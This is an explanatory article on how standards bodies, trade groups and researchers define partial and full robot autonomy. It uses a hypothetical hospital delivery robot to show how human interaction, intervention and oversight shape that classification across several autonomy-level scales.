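# Partial and full autonomy in robots, and what human interaction means for oversight

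## What the terms mean and where the distinction comes from

A robot's autonomy is its ability to do its intended task using its own state and sensing, without human intervention. Robots have this ability to different degrees. A partially autonomous robot does some of a task by itself, while a person contributes to its decisions or movements as it works, for instance by steering it through a doorway or approving a change of route. A fully autonomous robot completes a specified task in a specified setting without such contributions. The difference matters to anyone responsible for a robot because it affects who can notice and stop a mistake.

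Two bodies supply most of the vocabulary. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 8373, a standard that defines robotics terms. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which represents the robot industry, counts the robots sold each year. People often quote the two together, which causes some of the confusion about partial and full autonomy.

### Robots, devices and the people around them

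ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles things or positions them. "Actuated" means driven by motors or similar parts. The standard defines autonomy as the ability to do "intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". A note adds that the degree of autonomy in a particular application depends on the quality of the robot's decision-making and on its independence from humans. A robot can be very independent and still decide badly, such as a hospital robot that never asks for help but regularly takes medicine to the wrong ward.

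The definition of autonomy has been stable since 2012. An earlier draft, which the European standards committee CEN circulated as *Manipulating industrial robots* (2010), described autonomy as an ability to control movement and communication. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Vocabulary* (2012) introduced state and sensing, which later versions kept. The latest draft revision, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), dated 11 December, keeps the 2021 definition word for word. All four texts use the phrase "without human intervention", but the 2025 draft has no entry for "intervention", and neither do the general terms of the earlier texts.

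ISO uses "robotic device" for a machine that is built with robotic technology but lacks a defining feature of a robot. Examples include an unpowered exoskeleton and an arm that a person operates remotely. However, *Taxonomy and Standards in Robotics* (Haidegger, 2021), an encyclopedia entry that collects some thirty definitions of a robot, opens with one that allows a robot to be teleoperated.

Teleoperation is real-time control of a robot's motion by a person at another place. ISO lists bomb disposal, underwater inspection and surgery as examples. It refers to teleoperating a *robot* but classifies the teleoperated arm as a device. These uses are consistent if "teleoperation" describes how a machine is being controlled at a given moment and "device" describes what the machine is able to do. For example, a delivery robot under remote control for five minutes is still capable of autonomy,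 though it is not operating autonomously during that time.

ISO also defines some of the roles people have. The operator, in the 2021 edition, is the "person designated to start, monitor and stop the intended operation". The 2025 draft adds changing parameters and programs to the job. The 2012 edition also defined the recipient, who interacts with a service robot to benefit from its service. ISO gave the example of a patient receiving care from a medical robot, and said it defined the term to distinguish that person from the operator. The recipient is missing from the general terms of the 2021 edition and from the 2025 draft. This omission is unfortunate because the distinction clarifies much of what follows.

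Human–robot interaction covers both roles. ISO defines it as "information and action exchanges between human and robot to perform a task", through a user interface such as a microphone or a joystick. For oversight, it helps to drop the interface requirement and count any exchange of information or action during a task. Under this broader definition, a porter who pushes a stuck robot over a door sill has interacted with it, even if the robot wasn't designed to be pushed.

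An intervention is an interaction that changes what the robot does next, such as a correction, an approval, an answer or a stop.

### Where "partial" and "full" come from

IFR's web page on service robots, meaning robots that do useful tasks for people or equipment, quotes ISO's definition of autonomy. It then gives a range for service robots, from "partial autonomy - including human robot interaction" to "full autonomy - without active human robot ...". A reader can easily mistake this range for part of the ISO standard.

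The range is IFR's own interpretation. It is not in the general terms of the 2012 and 2021 editions, which define "robot", "autonomy" and "service robot", or anywhere in the 2025 draft. The standard refers to a "degree" of autonomy but does not name the ends of the scale.

The range from partial to full autonomy most likely survived from earlier definitions of a service robot after ISO had settled on one without it. *Service robotics* (Decker, Dillmann and colleagues, 2011) quotes a definition from IFR's website in May 2011, which IFR called preliminary, that a service robot "operates semi- or fully autonomously". It also quotes a 1994 definition by Fraunhofer IPA, a German engineering institute, in which a service robot works "either partially or fully automatically". Fraunhofer IPA now helps IFR to compile its yearly report.

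At least 75 percent of the national bodies voting on an ISO standard must approve it, whereas a trade federation can publish a sentence on its website without such a vote. ISO 8373 has no grade for full autonomy, so a manufacturer who advertises a robot as "fully autonomous under ISO 8373" is citing the standard incorrectly.

### Interaction and intervention

IFR's wording marks partial autonomy by the presence of *interaction* and full autonomy by the absence of active *intervention*. This is a bigger problem than the wording's origin, because a robot can interact with people often without any active intervention, and so meet both definitions.

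A museum guide robot is the clearest example. Its job is to talk to visitors, so it may do that all day without needing help from anyone. It is partially autonomous by the first half of IFR's sentence and fully autonomous by the second. The visitors are recipients in the sense of the 2012 edition. Someone still has to define the task before classifying an interaction, because a visitor who asks to skip a room changes the robot's route. If taking such requests is part of the job, the request is an input to the task rather than a sign that the robot needed help.

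A hypothetical hospital delivery robot is another example, in a setting where mistakes are more serious. It carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards, and its trips vary from day to day.

| What happens on the trip | Interaction? | Intervention? | Autonomy on that trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot leaves the medicine in a locker and meets nobody | No | No | Full |
| A nurse types in a code and takes the medicine | Yes | No | Full |
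| A bed blocks the corridor and a technician approves a detour | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| A technician drives the robot down the last corridor by remote control | Yes | Yes | Partial, with a stretch of teleoperation |

Both of IFR's descriptions fit the trip on which the nurse collects the medicine. The last column avoids this conflict by using the same test at both ends of the range, which is whether a person contributed to the robot's decisions or movements while it worked. Receiving the delivery, as the nurse did, doesn't count as contributing. The order to start the trip doesn't count either, because it came before the robot began work.

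*Service robots*, a page by the engineers' association IEEE, calls autonomy partial where a human operator "monitors and intervenes", and full where the system completes its task "without active supervision". The museum guide is fully autonomous under these definitions, because its visitors neither monitor it nor intervene. But the definitions don't cover a delivery that a technician watches on a screen throughout without touching the controls. The trip is not partially autonomous, because nobody intervened, or fully autonomous, because somebody was supervising. On the test of contribution it was fully autonomous, though one uneventful trip is weak evidence that the robot could do without the technician.

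### The standard's operating modes

ISO comes closer to distinguishing partial from full autonomy in its list of operating modes, which describe how and how much an operator intervenes in the control equipment. In the 2025 draft, the operator has direct control in manual mode, and the robot executes programmed tasks in automatic mode. The names of the other two modes refer to autonomy.

In semi-autonomous mode, the robot's program and a person's manual input determine the motion at the same time, and either can override the other. For example, when a porter walks beside the hospital robot and steers it through a crowded lobby with a joystick, the porter's steering overrides the path that the program had planned. If the porter steers towards a patient, the program can override the porter and brake. ISO also uses steering and collision avoidance as its examples of the two kinds of override.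 A person who shares control therefore cannot always overrule the program. Designers usually intend this, but it also means that the porter's joystick may have no effect when a sensor misreads a reflection on the floor as an obstacle.

ISO defines autonomous mode as one in which the robot accomplishes "its assigned mission without direct human intervention". Its example is a service robot waiting for a command. Although the robot is idle and depends on a person to begin, the example fits the definition because the command is an interaction rather than an intervention. It gives the robot a mission but does not help carry it out. The example therefore counts against reading "interaction" as a mark of partial autonomy.

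These modes do not correspond exactly to partial and full autonomy, however. When the bed blocks the corridor, the hospital robot stops, a technician approves the detour, and the robot drives on under its own control. The trip is partially autonomous because a person contributed to a decision. But the program and the technician never controlled the motion at the same time, so the robot was never in semi-autonomous mode. A buyer reading a specification therefore can't treat "semi-autonomous" and "partially autonomous" as synonyms.

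ISO excludes *direct* intervention from autonomous mode, and IFR excludes *active* intervention from full autonomy, but neither the ISO draft nor IFR's page defines its qualifier. A company could argue that a remote worker who clicks "approve" fifty times a day, but never steers, intervenes neither directly nor actively. Counting approvals and answers as interventions rules out that argument.

A mode is also temporary. The hospital robot could pass through several modes on one trip, so anyone describing its autonomy has to specify the task and the setting as well as the machine.

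### Working without help and choosing goals

In both of ISO's phrases, "intended tasks" and "assigned mission", someone other than the robot sets the goal. A robot that cleans a station floor every night without help is fully autonomous at that task, even though it has no part in deciding whether the floor needs cleaning. In everyday speech and much of philosophy, autonomy instead suggests self-government. Academic usage is broader still. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* distinguishes six forms of autonomy and lists operational and intentional autonomy separately.

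A robot can have more of one ability and less of the other. A hospital robot might decide for itself which ward to serve first but still need a porter to open every door. Another might open doors, ride lifts and avoid beds all day without help while following a fixed list of deliveries. When a robot works unaided, the hospital's worry is that nobody will notice a failure. A robot that sets its own priorities may delay urgent medicine even though nothing has malfunctioned.

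A machine can also need no help and still not count as autonomous. Automated guided vehicles follow a path set by markers or outside commands. One might run for a week with nobody near it, but IFR's *World Robotics* (2025) classes it as a robotic device rather than a robot, because it cannot determine its own path. The same report calls "autonomous mobile robot" a marketing term and "autonomous" redundant, since a robot is autonomous by definition. A buyer can therefore infer very little from "autonomous" in a product's name about how much help the product needs.

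### What the sales figures count

IFR's statistics, the usual source for how many service robots companies sell, include some machines that don't work alone. IFR counts only robots in its industrial statistics, but in some classes of its service and medical statistics it also counts robotic devices, mainly where the law prohibits autonomy or the machine's purpose requires little of it. The web page for IFR's *World Robotics* gives surgery robots as the example of a legal bar. IFR also counts devices in classes such as search and rescue, security, rehabilitation and care at home. In inspection and maintenance, it leaves out machines that work purely by manual remote control and requires at least some basic autonomous function, such as navigation.

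The newest figures, from an IFR release reproduced in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), show that almost 250,000 professional service robots were sold in 2025. Some 117,500 of them were for transport and logistics, the kind of work that the hospital robot does. IFR makes no exception for this class, so these robots should all have some autonomy, but sales figures can't show how often people step in to help them. About 7,000 of the year's sales were full-size humanoids. According to the release, most current applications of humanoids are specialized and "often require human teleoperation".

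### What oversight consists of

Oversight is the ability of responsible people to know what a robot is doing, to change or stop it, and to answer for it. ISO defines the operator as the person who starts, monitors and stops the robot, so the operator can know what it is doing and has some ability to intervene. The 2025 draft also lets the operator change the robot's program. Neither definition covers who answers for the result, so appointing an operator does not by itself settle responsibility.

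A hospital can easily have one part of oversight without the others. A technician with a camera feed and no working stop control can see that a robot is heading for the wrong ward but can't stop it. A visitor can halt the robot with the emergency stop without knowing what it was doing. The hospital's managers may have to answer to a patient's family for a delivery that no one saw.

A robot can interact with people without being overseen by them. A museum guide robot may speak to hundreds of visitors in a day, none of whom has the job of checking it. A supervisor is the person assigned to oversee a robot while it works. The supervisor may not interact with the robot for hours, but is still overseeing it if they can see what is going on and stop it in time.

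Oversight is the ability to intervene, and a supervisor can have it without ever intervening. A delivery is fully autonomous if nobody contributed during it, whether a supervisor was ready to act but had no need to or the control room was empty. When the control room is empty, the hospital has to rely on what it checked before the robot set off, what the robot does by itself when something goes wrong, and the records it can examine afterwards.

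## Sorting human contact to tell partial from full autonomy

An assessor can apply the test of contribution to a real job by stating the task, setting and period, listing every human contact in that period, and marking those in which a person contributed while the robot worked. If any contact is marked, the job was partially autonomous, unless a person controlled the motion from start to finish, in which case it was teleoperation.

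An unmarked list indicates full autonomy only if the robot also completed the task. If a robot stops behind a bed and waits there until its battery runs out, nobody has helped it, but it has not delivered the medicine.

### Task, setting and period

The way a task is worded can alone determine whether a robot counts as partially or fully autonomous. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) describes a person who carries a robot vacuum cleaner from room to room and leaves it to clean each one. The paper classes this as shared autonomy because the person and the robot take turns. The vacuum is partially autonomous if the task is to clean the house, but fully autonomous if the task is to clean one room, since it does that without help.

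The setting matters because people can change it to suit the robot. If porters have to open the ward doors, every delivery needs their help. Once the hospital installs automatic doors, the same robot with the same software may make the trip alone. A second hospital with heavy fire doors shouldn't expect the same result.

Whoever judges the robot should choose the period to assess before looking at the records. Otherwise they could easily pick a good stretch and leave out a request for help that came just after it.

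### Which contacts count

The table applies the test to ten kinds of contact that the hospital delivery robot might have.

| Contact | Counts against full autonomy? | Reason | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal: a pharmacist sends the robot to a ward | No | The order comes before the work starts | Yes, if someone changes the destination on the way |
| Approving: a technician accepts a detour | Yes | The robot waits for a person's decision | Yes, if the approval is a planned step |
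| Answering a question: a technician tells the robot which door to use | Yes | The person supplies a judgement that the robot lacks | Yes, if the person receiving the delivery answers |
| Correcting: a technician turns the robot back from the wrong ward | Yes | The person's decision replaces the robot's | No |
| Steering: a porter uses the joystick | Yes | The person controls the movement | No |
| Freeing the robot: a porter lifts it over a door sill | Yes | The person supplies the movement | Yes, if a passer-by does it |
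| Being served: a nurse enters a code and takes the medicine | No | The handover is the purpose of the trip | No |
| Passing by: a visitor crosses the corridor and the robot brakes | No | The robot detects the visitor and decides to brake | Yes, if the visitor clears a path for it |
| Maintaining: a mechanic replaces a wheel | Only during a trip | Between trips the robot is not working | Yes |
| Stopping: a porter presses the emergency stop | Yes | The person ends the movement | Yes, if the stop was unnecessary |

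Several of these disputes come from small differences in definitions. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, 2008), which sets out the terms for a project sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an intervention as an "unanticipated action or input by a human required to complete a task". By this definition, an approval that the operating plan requires at every lift is not an intervention, because it is anticipated. A manufacturer could then improve a robot's rating by adding human help to the plan wherever the robot is weak. The approval should count, since the robot can't enter the lift until somebody decides that it may.

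If a nurse redirects the robot halfway to a ward, it is simplest to treat the first task as ended and the new destination as a second task. This doesn't work when new goals come too often. Huang's definition of teleoperation includes cases where the operator "assigns incremental goals on a continuous basis". A technician who gives a robot moving at 1 m/s a new destination every ten metres is steering it by setting a goal every ten seconds.

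Answers from the person receiving the delivery need similar care. Typing in a code is part of the handover. But if the robot can't tell the locker from a linen cupboard and asks the nurse which is which, the nurse is helping it decide, so the answer counts as a sign of partial autonomy.

Sources differ on whether maintenance counts as human intervention. Huang lists five human roles: supervisor, teammate, operator, mechanic or developer, and bystander. The companion volume, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007), considers only supervisors, teammates and operators when setting a level of autonomy, so it leaves out the mechanic. Kim and colleagues treat human help with a broken wheel as an intervention. Timing settles most such cases. Changing a wheel in the middle of a delivery counts as an intervention because it gets the robot moving again,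 whereas changing it in the workshop overnight does not. Similarly, a porter who plugs in a robot halfway through a delivery has helped it, but a robot that drives itself to its dock needs no help.

Sorting by role also gives the wrong answer when a visitor lifts the stuck robot over a sill. The visitor is a bystander, but the robot would have stayed where it was without help. It is better to judge what the person did than what their job was. Moving a trolley out of the robot's way also counts as help, but stepping aside in a corridor is part of the setting, because people do that for any traffic.

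The hardest case is an emergency stop that nobody needed. Huang defines an emergency stop as one that cuts power to all moving functions, overrides every other control, and requires an operator to reset the robot before it can continue. If a child presses the button while the robot is working properly, counting the stop makes the robot look less capable than it is. But leaving it out means guessing what would have happened without it, and with a less obvious stop that guess would often favour whoever wants a good score. It is safer to count every stop and record the reason beside it.

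### Ten minutes, a shift and a year

Some invented figures for the hospital delivery robot show how much depends on the period. The robot moves at 1 m/s and works for 28 minutes on average before it needs help, which takes a person 2 minutes. A person is therefore helping for 2 minutes of an average 30-minute cycle, or 6.7 percent of the time.

Assume also that requests come at random and at a constant rate while the robot works. The chance that it works for *t* minutes without needing help is then e^(−*t*/28). For ten minutes this gives e^(−0.357), or about 0.70.

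| Period | Requests expected | Chance of no request | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes, enough for a 600-metre delivery | About one in three such periods | 70% | Full on most deliveries, partial on the others |
| One eight-hour shift | 16 | About 1 in 28 million | Partial |
| A year with one shift a day | 5,840 | Practically none | Partial |

A manufacturer could truthfully say that the robot makes seven in ten of these deliveries with full autonomy, and a hospital manager that it has never got through a shift without help. A nurse waiting for one box of medicine cares about the ten-minute delivery, but the manager cares about the whole eight-hour shift because she has to find 32 minutes of somebody's time in each one.

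Over a year the help adds up to about 195 hours, and the list of contacts grows to include mechanics replacing worn wheels and technicians redrawing the map when a ward moves. A better robot that never asked for help on a trip would be fully autonomous over every shift, but whether it was fully autonomous over the year would depend on the task. Work done on the parked robot doesn't count if the task is to make the deliveries, but it does count if the task is to keep a delivery service running all year, because the robot then relies on people to do part of the task.

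"Partial autonomy" covers a wide range. It includes a robot that needs one answer from a person each year and a robot that a porter steers by joystick all day. A useful report therefore gives the number of interventions and the time they took along with the classification.

### How researchers use the word

Published research often omits the information needed for this procedure. Kim and colleagues searched two conferences and two journals on human–robot interaction for work that used "autonomy" or a related word in its title, abstract or keywords, up to July 2023. Excluding shorter formats such as videos and extended abstracts left 500 papers. Only 98 of these defined robot autonomy explicitly, and Kim and colleagues inferred a definition from the text of another 137. A further 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous robot". The remaining 27 mentioned robot autonomy only when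 summarizing earlier work, or were about human autonomy.

Fewer than one in five papers explicitly defined the word. The count of implied definitions is less certain. Four researchers agreed on the categories using 40 papers, but a single researcher classified most of the other 460.

The table shows how many papers used each of the review's six forms of autonomy. Some papers used more than one, so the counts add up to more than 235.

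| Form | What it measures | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | How far human operators stay out of the robot's work while it runs | 178 |
| Shared | How far an operator and the robot both take a purposeful part | 49 |
| Cognitive | How far the robot reasons, decides or learns | 34 |
| Non-deterministic | How much of its behaviour nobody specified in advance | 18 |
| Physical | How far the robot can act physically, including its freedom to move and its energy supply | 4 |
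| Intentional | How far the robot directs its own actions towards a goal it represents | 3 |

The sorting procedure measures operational autonomy, which is also the form that three quarters of the defining papers describe. Mixing the forms can make findings seem contradictory. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which greater autonomy increased people's trust in a robot and another in which it reduced trust. The first seems to have varied how much humans intervened and the second how capable the robot's thinking appeared, so the results need not conflict.

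Their sample ends before most of the work on robots that use large language models, which has not made the terminology more consistent. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 86 studies of such robots and observed that earlier reviews of the field often overlooked levels of autonomy.

### Measuring the human and the robot separately

Kim and colleagues put human and robot involvement on separate axes. They reject the assumption, found in many scales, that control is a fixed quantity, so that if a person does 90 percent of the work the robot must do 10 percent. Their examples are a teleoperated robot and a swarm of drones. Both need a lot of human involvement, so a scale based on the operator alone would rate both as low in autonomy. But the teleoperated robot does nothing without its operator, while the drones also pursue goals on their own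 as the operator directs them.

The difference matters when the operator's connection fails. The teleoperated robot will probably stand idle, but the drones may continue towards their last goal, so someone needs to have planned what they will do unattended. A hospital that recorded only its technician's workload would miss this difference.

A robot that wanders at random with nobody controlling it is the reverse case. It has full operational autonomy but no intentional autonomy, because it has no goal. We can learn little about a robot from an empty list of human contacts until someone has stated what the robot was supposed to achieve.

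### How hard the job was

Huang and colleagues point out that a washing machine completes its cycle without any help, so an autonomous machine's capability is poorly measured by its independence from humans alone. Their framework, ALFUS, adds mission complexity and environmental complexity as further axes.

Human independence is the axis closest to the sorting procedure. Its measures include the time people spend intervening divided by the total mission time, the share of the plan that people prepared, and the operator's workload. Mission complexity includes the number of subtasks, the need to work with others, and how much the robot must plan as it goes.

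Huang and colleagues propose measuring environmental complexity as the number of choices open to the robot divided by the number that would serve its mission. In a flat, empty field every direction is acceptable, so the ratio is 1. If the hospital robot reaches a junction with four ways out and beds block three of them, the ratio is 4. If no choice works, the ratio is infinite. The ratio doesn't capture some kinds of difficulty. A railway and a tunnel through rubble can each offer only one way forward, which gives both a ratio of 1, so the framework also includes a grade for how tightly the robot has to fit.

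ALFUS's draft scale of human independence, which runs from 0 to 10, associates level 7 with human interaction for 6 to 35 percent of the time. The hospital robot, at 6.7 percent, is just inside this range. But the scale associates a person who "approves decisions" with level 4, and the robot's technician approves detours, so the robot is at level 7 by the amount of help it gets but level 4 by the kind of help. The time measure can also mislead because it depends on how long each request takes. If technicians learned to handle each one in 90 seconds, the share would fall to 5.1 percent, below the range for level 7, though the robot would still stop for help after every 28 minutes of work.

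The working group behind ALFUS generally agreed that combining the three axes into one number was too simple. A robot that scores 5 on each axis has the same total as one that scores 2 for its mission, 5 for its environment and 8 for independence, but the two would suit very different jobs. The group also left open whether a level describes a robot in general or at a particular moment. For the hospital robot, human involvement is zero during a clean delivery, total while a technician drives it by remote control, and 6.7 percent on average. Stating the period makes it clear which figure someone means.

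ALFUS was still unfinished in 2007. Its early work focused on a US Army programme, and many of its measures had no agreed scale. It remains useful here as a reminder that any verdict of full autonomy should come with a description of the task and setting, because a machine as limited as a washing machine can also be fully autonomous.

### Whether designers and distant operators count

David Mindell, a historian of engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who has also built deep-sea robots, thinks the search for full autonomy is a mistake. In *Our Robots, Ourselves*, Mindell (2015) calls full autonomy a myth. Someone has to give a machine its purpose and use what it produces, so a machine independent of all human direction would be useless. A machine's behavior also continues to depend on its designers' assumptions, perhaps years after they wrote the code. Anyone who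 looks far enough around an apparently autonomous system will find what he calls a "wrapper of human control".

Mindell's main example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed, and the flight computers handed control to pilots who were not ready for it. According to Mindell, the computers could have kept flying without the airspeed data, but programmers who were nowhere near the aircraft had decided in advance that the computers should not.

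Mindell also makes an empirical claim, that people tend to add approvals and interventions as robots move closer to human lives and valuable resources. In an interview, MIT News' *Q&A*, Mindell gave the example of the Predator drone, which the US Air Force first imagined flying without human assistance but which came to need hundreds of people to operate. A 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, similarly stressed that "all autonomous systems are supervised by human operators at some level", as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes it in *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*. The report also called for the military to use autonomy more aggressively, so the board evidently didn't think that human supervision made the idea of autonomy meaningless.

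In the 2015 MIT News article *Robots and us*, Mindell predicted that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind of automated car. Robotaxis now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. This counts against the idea that people always return to the controls, though the cars can still request advice from remote staff.

The conceptual argument that having a designer rules out full autonomy would rule it out for every machine, so the term would no longer separate a robot that a porter steered to the ward from one that went alone. Kim and colleagues mention a similar problem in philosophy: if only a self-caused person is autonomous, then arguably nobody is. Most accounts of human autonomy require less. For robots, the requirement can similarly be relaxed by judging autonomy over a stated task and period. Huang defines a fully autonomous robot as one that completes its mission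 "within a defined scope", and Mindell accepts that machines act on their own "for certain periods of time".

The search for flight 447, which Mindell also describes, illustrates the reply. At any time, two underwater robots were scanning the seabed with sonar while a third spent three hours on the ship, where engineers downloaded its data, charged its batteries and gave it a new search plan. After five days the engineers spotted debris in the sonar images and sent the robots back to photograph it. If nobody directed a robot during a dive, it was fully autonomous at surveying its part of the seabed. Finding the aircraft was a different task over a longer period, and there people chose where to look and recognized what the robots had recorded. Mindell is therefore right about the search as a whole, even though the robots may have been fully autonomous during each dive.

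People seem to care who programmed a robot as well as whether anyone is controlling it at the time. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people how much control they would feel over four versions of a household robot. On a five-point scale, ratings were about 2.0 points lower when an outsider operated the robot than when participants operated it themselves. Ratings were only 0.9 points lower when the robot acted autonomously on the user's own program, but about 1.9 points lower when the manufacturer had written the program. The sample was small and young, and participants imagined using the robots rather than living with them.

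According to Hathaway's review of *Our Robots, Ourselves*, Mindell would instead ask where the people are, which people they are, what they are doing and when. The list of contacts records this for the period under review. A hospital can keep a second list of decisions people made beforehand and who made them, such as who chose the distance at which the robot brakes for a patient. Those decisions don't make a delivery partially autonomous, but the hospital will need to know who made them if the robot brakes too late.

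## Choosing a scale of autonomy levels

A hospital that knows its delivery robot is partially autonomous still has to decide whether a technician should approve every detour, watch every trip or only respond when the robot requests help. Since the 1970s, engineers have drawn up numbered scales that divide autonomy more finely. The scales measure different things, so a machine at level 5 on one can need more help than a machine at level 4 on another.

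A level usually describes what the designers expect people to do on every job, while a list of human contacts records what people did on one job. On any of these scales, full autonomy begins at the lowest level where the design does not need a person to contribute to the robot's decisions or movements while it works, although most of the scales use the word "full" only for a higher level.

### Who makes each decision

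Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known scale in 1978, for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Its ten levels describe how a person and a computer share a decision. The table follows the version in *Autonomy*, a web page about human–robot interaction.

| Level | What the computer does | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | None |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Partial |
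| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Partial |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Partial |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if a person approves | Partial |
| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes it within a set time | On the boundary |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Full |
| 8 | Acts, then reports if a person asks | Full |
| 9 | Acts, then reports if it decides to | Full |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Full |

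A hospital robot at level 6 might announce a detour and set off after 30 seconds unless a technician objects. If nobody objects, the trip counts as fully autonomous because no human contributed to it. But the records would look the same whether the technician had considered the detour or had never seen the announcement. A hospital that moves from level 5 to level 6 to save time loses its evidence that anyone checked.

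Levels 7 to 10 differ only in what the robot tells the person afterwards, so they measure how much an overseer knows, not how much help the robot needs. For example, two robots could drive identically even if one reports every detour and the other never reports any.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies levels separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. When a bed blocks the corridor, the hospital robot detects it, works out that the gap is too narrow, picks a detour and drives it. Only the choice of detour needs a technician's approval, so the robot would rate high on three functions and 5 on deciding. In this model, a robot is fully autonomous only if nobody contributes to any of the four functions. A nurse who tells the robot that the object ahead is a linen cupboard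 has contributed to the analysis, even if the robot then decides and drives by itself.

Four ratings describe a machine more fully than one, but they make machines harder to compare. For example, a machine that diagnoses an illness unaided and leaves the treatment to a doctor is not clearly more or less automated than one that chooses and gives the treatment after a doctor has made the diagnosis.

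*Autonomy* also reports that the researchers Miller and Parasuraman suggest assigning a level to each subtask works best, because a level for the whole job is an average. A robot at level 10 for steering and level 1 for opening doors would average 5.5. That falls between the levels for human approval and human veto, although no one approves or vetoes anything this robot does.

### Scales for robots, cars, surgery and software

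Beer, Fisk and Rogers published a scale specifically for robots in 2014. They divided a task into sensing, planning and acting, and considered whether a person, the robot or both did each part. Their lowest levels are manual work (level 1), teleoperation (2) and assisted teleoperation (3), in which the robot can steer away from an obstacle. In batch processing (4), a person makes the plan and the robot carries it out. In decision support (5), both suggest plans but the person chooses.

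From level 6 up, the robot performs most of the task. In shared control with human initiative (6), a person watches and may step in if the robot has difficulty. In shared control with robot initiative (7), the robot asks for help when it has difficulty. In executive control (8), the person gives only a broad goal, such as a destination. In supervisory control (9), a person monitors the robot continuously and can override it. At full autonomy (10), nobody is involved.

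If full autonomy means that no human contributes to the robot's work, it begins at level 8, because setting a destination beforehand and watching without stepping in don't count as contributions. Beer and colleagues reserve the term for level 10, which has no supervisor either. A person watches more closely at level 9 than at level 8, so human attention doesn't fall steadily as the levels rise.

Their steps for assigning a level start with the task and the environment. The assessor then works out which parts of sensing, planning and acting the robot should do and how far it can do each, and picks the level that fits. Finally, the assessor considers how that level will affect the people involved, for example their workload and trust in the robot. Starting with the task helps avoid giving a robot a level that it reaches only in demonstrations.

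The most influential scale is for road vehicles. SAE International, an engineering association, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. The levels depend on who must watch the road and who must act when the automation reaches its limits.

| Level | SAE's name | Who watches the road | Who acts at the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver |
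| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Car | A person, when the car asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | Car | Car, within its operating domain |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Car | Car, wherever a person could drive |

On the SAE scale, level 3 is the highest level of partial autonomy, because the car still needs someone ready to drive when alerted. A level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop, but it is limited to an operating domain, which is the set of places, conditions and speeds in which a vehicle or robot is approved to work. Level 5 removes that limit but doesn't reduce the human help needed inside the domain. A level 4 car keeps its level even if remote staff advise it when it is stuck, though a trip on which they did so would be only partially autonomous.

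SAE's levels assign duties, and a driver's duties can differ from what the driver contributes to a trip. A level 2 car may complete a short trip on an empty motorway without its driver touching anything, but the driver still has to watch throughout. It would be dangerous to conclude from such a trip that the driver could have slept.

*Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* reports that consumers are often confused about what their cars can do, and proposes telling them only whether they are "driving" or "riding". These words suit levels 2 and 4 well but level 3 badly, because a person there is riding until the car asks for help and driving soon afterwards. Problems typically arise where automation meets the people who still have a role in it, according to *To automate or not to automate*, and at level 3 that role can change during a trip.

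Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a similar scale for surgical robots, also from 0 to 5, in *Science Robotics* in 2017. A robot whose arms only copy the surgeon's hands is at level 0, however precise it is. At level 1 the robot guides or steadies the surgeon's movements, and at level 2 it performs a task such as a row of stitches once the surgeon starts it. At level 3 it proposes plans for the surgeon to choose from or approve. A level 4 robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, and a level 5 robot needs no doctor. Full autonomy can begin at level 2 for a single row of stitches, but for a whole operation it begins at level 4 if the doctor only watches.

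Recent scales for AI agents, which are programs that take actions such as searching the web or running code, often define levels by the user's role. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make the user an operator at level 1, then a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and finally an observer, who can only monitor the agent and use an emergency off-switch. They treat the level as a design choice, because a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. They place full autonomy at level 5, but warn that a level 4 agent can be about as risky if it needs only a simple approval to proceed. Their "user" can also be another AI agent, so an agent with an approver may still have no person overseeing it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same five roles and calls for stricter controls at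 higher levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) instead bases its five levels on who may start a task, divide it up, carry it out and change how people and AI work together.

### The hospital robot on three scales

Suppose a bed blocks the corridor, and the hospital robot stops, waits for a technician to approve a detour, and then finishes its delivery. J3016 covers only road vehicles, so applying one of its levels to this robot is an analogy.

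| Scale | Level | Reason | Partial or full? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 5 of 10 | The robot waits for a person to approve its choice | Partial |
| Beer, Fisk and Rogers | 7 of 10 | The robot does the whole task but asks for help when stuck | Partial |
| SAE J3016 | 4, on a scale from 0 to 5 | The robot stops safely by itself, and the technician advises it without driving | Full by design, partial on this trip |

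The answers differ because Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe one decision, Beer and colleagues' describe how people and the robot divide the whole task, and SAE's describe who has to keep the situation safe. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this robot as level 4 out of 5 while a competitor described the same behaviour as level 5 out of 10.

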